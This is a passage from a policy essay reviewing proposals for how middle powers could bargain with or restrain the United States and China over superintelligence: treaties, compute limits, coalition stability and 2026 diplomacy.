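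Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance on the kinds of research they would not tolerate. If a country continued such research, members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, a member could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

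Amadori and colleagues hope each new member would make staying outside more expensive, until one superpower joined and the other had to follow. The plan doesn't rely on a future leader's promise, because it aims to stop anyone from becoming that powerful. But members would have to give up American and Chinese AI services, which many of their companies already depend on. Amadori and colleagues also acknowledge that a superpower that thought it was close to superintelligence might accept a few years of economic isolation in return for permanent dominance. They therefore want the treaty in place before AI automates AI research.

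### A treaty led by the superpowers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft agreement written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The coalition would prohibit training runs that used more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those that used between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is lower than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek's R1. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI.

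The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governed the agreement. The council could later admit states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development". That might include the Netherlands or South Korea, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Other countries could join without a seat and would receive security and access to computing for permitted uses. Countries that refused to join might face sanctions.

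Middle powers have some leverage, because Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, another developer would catch up in a couple of years, though they also expect the two superpowers to have enough influence to bring in or suppress anyone else. Most middle powers would lose little from the ban itself, because they don't train models near the frontier. The ban would also keep the leader's outside option from rising, which would be worth more to middle powers than an unenforceable promise of 40.

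The draft acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* similarly finds that room for a moratorium is currently limited.

### Davidson's two stages

Tom Davidson of Forethought assumes that superintelligence will probably be American and asks how middle powers could avoid being crushed by it. In the first stage of his plan, they keep as much economic and military leverage as they can. He argues that they should demand the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable AI for their armed forces. He also wants them to build factories, robots and batteries, which become more useful as AI improves, rather than try to build frontier AI themselves.

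In the second stage, middle powers use their leverage to bind the leader. They should first ask for a pause. If the United States refuses, they should demand that any superintelligence it builds not help it attack or dominate them. Davidson thinks success at either stage would be enough, because middle powers could either stay strong enough to protect themselves or rely on the AI's refusal to be used against them. But the second stage depends partly on the first, because middle powers that lose their leverage will have little with which to demand these commitments. Davidson therefore wants them to push for the commitments from the start.

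He also asks whether the rest of the world should want the plan to succeed, and admits that he is biased as a British resident. If middle powers were strong, a political failure in Washington would not be a failure everywhere. They might press the United States to stay democratic and to slow down reckless AI development. But more strong states could mean more wars and make bioweapons harder to control. Alerting governments to superintelligence might also speed up the race.

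### Whether a coalition would hold

The leading state can break up a coalition without fighting it by offering some members more than they would get by staying. Suppose ten middle powers share the 40 from the earlier example, so each gets 4. If three leave, the coalition collapses and each remaining member gets 0.6. The leader can offer three members 5 each and keep about 81, compared with 60 if the coalition holds.

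A fine for leaving might keep the members together. To deter a member that expected the others to stay, the fine would have to exceed 1. But a member that expected a collapse would get 5 by leaving and 0.6 by staying, so the fine would have to exceed 4.4, and if the collapse happened, there might be no members left to collect it.

The United States has already tried something like this with trade. In 2026 it wanted to restrict Canada's freedom to form new trade alliances, according to GZERO Media's *Stuck in the middle?*, and Prime Minister Mark Carney gave this as one reason tariff talks failed in August. The United States then put a 50 per cent tariff on at least $20 billion of Canadian goods, and Canada matched it. This suggests that a determined government can resist, although American control of frontier AI could be harder to resist than a tariff.

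The first version of the middle-power treaty did not deal with bilateral pressure, as a co-author conceded in an online discussion. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the coalition would need members who truly feared superintelligence. A government that expected an American victory to end its independence would be hard to bribe.

Middle powers also disagree when Washington does nothing to divide them. In *Las limitaciones del plan de las potencias medias*, a column published in Spanish by Búsqueda, Financial Times columnist Gideon Rachman doubts that they can escape dependence on the superpowers for technology or energy. When he wrote, Mistral, often called Europe's leading AI company, was worth about $24 billion, while Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion. If Europe replaced American gas with renewable energy, it would need Chinese batteries and solar panels.

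Rachman also sees no one who could speak for the group. Five European governments, the European Commission and the European Council all want places in talks on Ukraine. Japan and South Korea have long had tense relations, and India would object to being called a middle power. India's objection could be awkward for a treaty whose population threshold is very hard to reach without it.

In the GZERO Media article, Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, expects middle powers to do best on narrow issues where they don't directly confront the United States or China. Ten European countries, for instance, launched a joint missile-defence project in July 2026. By her reasoning, a shared system for testing AI models should be much easier to create than a treaty that threatens Washington with an embargo.

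### Threatening to turn to China

Davidson thinks that middle powers need an alternative to American AI and that China is the only one. He argues that if Washington denies them access, they should be willing to sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. He admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider.

Japan and Taiwan would find it very hard to make such a threat believable, because they rely on the United States for protection against China. Davidson also wants middle powers to support American foreign policy, which would make it harder for Washington to believe they might leave.

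A threat can still have some effect if nobody is sure it is a bluff. Suppose the United States values keeping its suppliers at 50 and sees a 10 per cent chance that they will leave. It should then be willing to make concessions worth up to 5 to keep them. Middle powers can also move closer to China without changing sides. Within days of signing the American supply-chain declaration in November, Australia agreed to hold a dialogue with China on AI safety, according to The Standard's *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, and Singapore's prime minister spoke of working with China on AI in healthcare and manufacturing. Such contacts require little sacrifice, but neither country is offering to send China chips that Washington wants.

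One reader of Davidson's plan proposed that Britain instead threaten to take over Google DeepMind or the chip designer Arm, both registered there. If Britain took over DeepMind, however, the researchers could leave and Google would still have its American data centres.

### What the great powers settle between themselves

The United States and China may also settle the rules for AI without consulting other countries. In September 2026 President Trump and President Xi agreed in Washington to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold a "US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its announcement, the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

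Trump did not want to go much further. He claimed that the United States was ahead by at least a year and said, "I'm not looking to open it up," as quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This fits the insurance argument, since a leader confident of winning sees less need to share.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. China's account included a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China had objected.

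Trump and Xi then met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin. Rachman called the three-way meeting inconsequential but sinister, because only the United States, China and Russia had places at the table. Carney had warned in January that countries without a place at the table would be on the menu.

The Shenzhen summit supports Rachman's worry about who decides, but it also shows that the great powers have agreed on little so far. Neither side can yet carry out the inspections that an agreement on military AI would need. Middle powers that had inspectors ready would have a better claim to a seat on a council like the one Scher and colleagues describe.

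### Preparing at home

Leicht argued in January 2026 that AI safety advocates were giving middle powers the wrong advice, often asking them to use their resources to slow AI development elsewhere even when this conflicted with their own interests. He thought this reduced the advocates' influence with governments that might otherwise have listened. He wanted advocates to help these countries adopt AI, build resilience and avoid strategic mistakes, goals he considered neglected and easier to achieve.

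A hospital that can keep running without American AI is useful whether or not anyone signs a treaty, and it also improves the country's outside option. In the bargaining example, middle powers gain 1 point in the agreement for every 2 points they add to their outside option. Leicht accepts that countries in a stronger position might later be able to influence AI development again.

But no amount of preparation at home would protect Canada from an accident in California. National strategies can also lead countries to compete for the same data centres and chips. Leicht himself has suggested that allied democracies build their own frontier models together, for about $500 billion over four years, or roughly 0.6 per cent a year of the combined output of the G7 countries outside the United States. Davidson thinks middle powers would find it very hard to catch up.

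### If the lead never becomes decisive

All these plans could be unnecessary if AI spreads quickly. The leader's outside option would then stay well below 90, and middle powers could buy good models from several suppliers. A country that had traded its best chip technology for guaranteed access could have kept the technology and bought access cheaply.

Suppose an agreement costs middle powers 3 a year in concessions. It raises their income from 6 to 16 if the lead becomes decisive and brings them nothing otherwise. Signing is worthwhile only if they see more than a 30 per cent chance of a decisive lead. If the agreement cost 0.5 a year, the threshold would be 5 per cent. The argument for acting early is much stronger for cheap measures than for expensive ones, unless governments also want to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

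Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend keeping options open where the right choice is unclear, but warn that countries that wait until they are certain may act too late. Taiwan, for example, could not have known in the early 1980s how valuable its investment in semiconductors would become. Governments could also write agreements that take effect only if the gap between American and freely available models passes a certain size. They would have to agree on how to measure the gap, but they would pay for most of the protection only if they needed it.

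### What governments proposed in 2026

Most government proposals have been far more modest than these treaties. In his Davos speech in January, Carney called for an alliance of middle powers, and Canada has since signed statements on "sovereign technology" and AI with several countries. Its April agreement with Finland covers AI adoption, telecoms and high-performance computing, according to Digital Watch's *Canada and Finland set out sovereign technology and AI cooperation agenda*. The two governments could share computers and expertise, which would improve their outside options a little.

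In September, 20 countries and the European Union called for measures to control frontier AI models. Norway and Finland led the effort, and the signatories included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China had not signed. Britain did not sign either, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), though Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised at the United Nations that Britain would lead work on a global agreement.

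Chatham House describes the joint statement as "just a call to action". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, went a little further in October, calling for like-minded countries to form coalitions that would build AI as well as govern it. That month a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to draw up a Middle Power Charter, modelled on the Atlantic Charter of 1941. Tapscott (2026), in *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*, wants the charter to include cooperation on digital technology among trusted partners.

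Britain may have the most reason to ask for binding terms. Its AI Security Institute had been testing Anthropic's new models, but in summer 2026 the company withheld its latest one for the first time, according to The National's *As Trump’s America goes it alone on AI* (2026). In 2027 Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, and it plans to make AI a priority.
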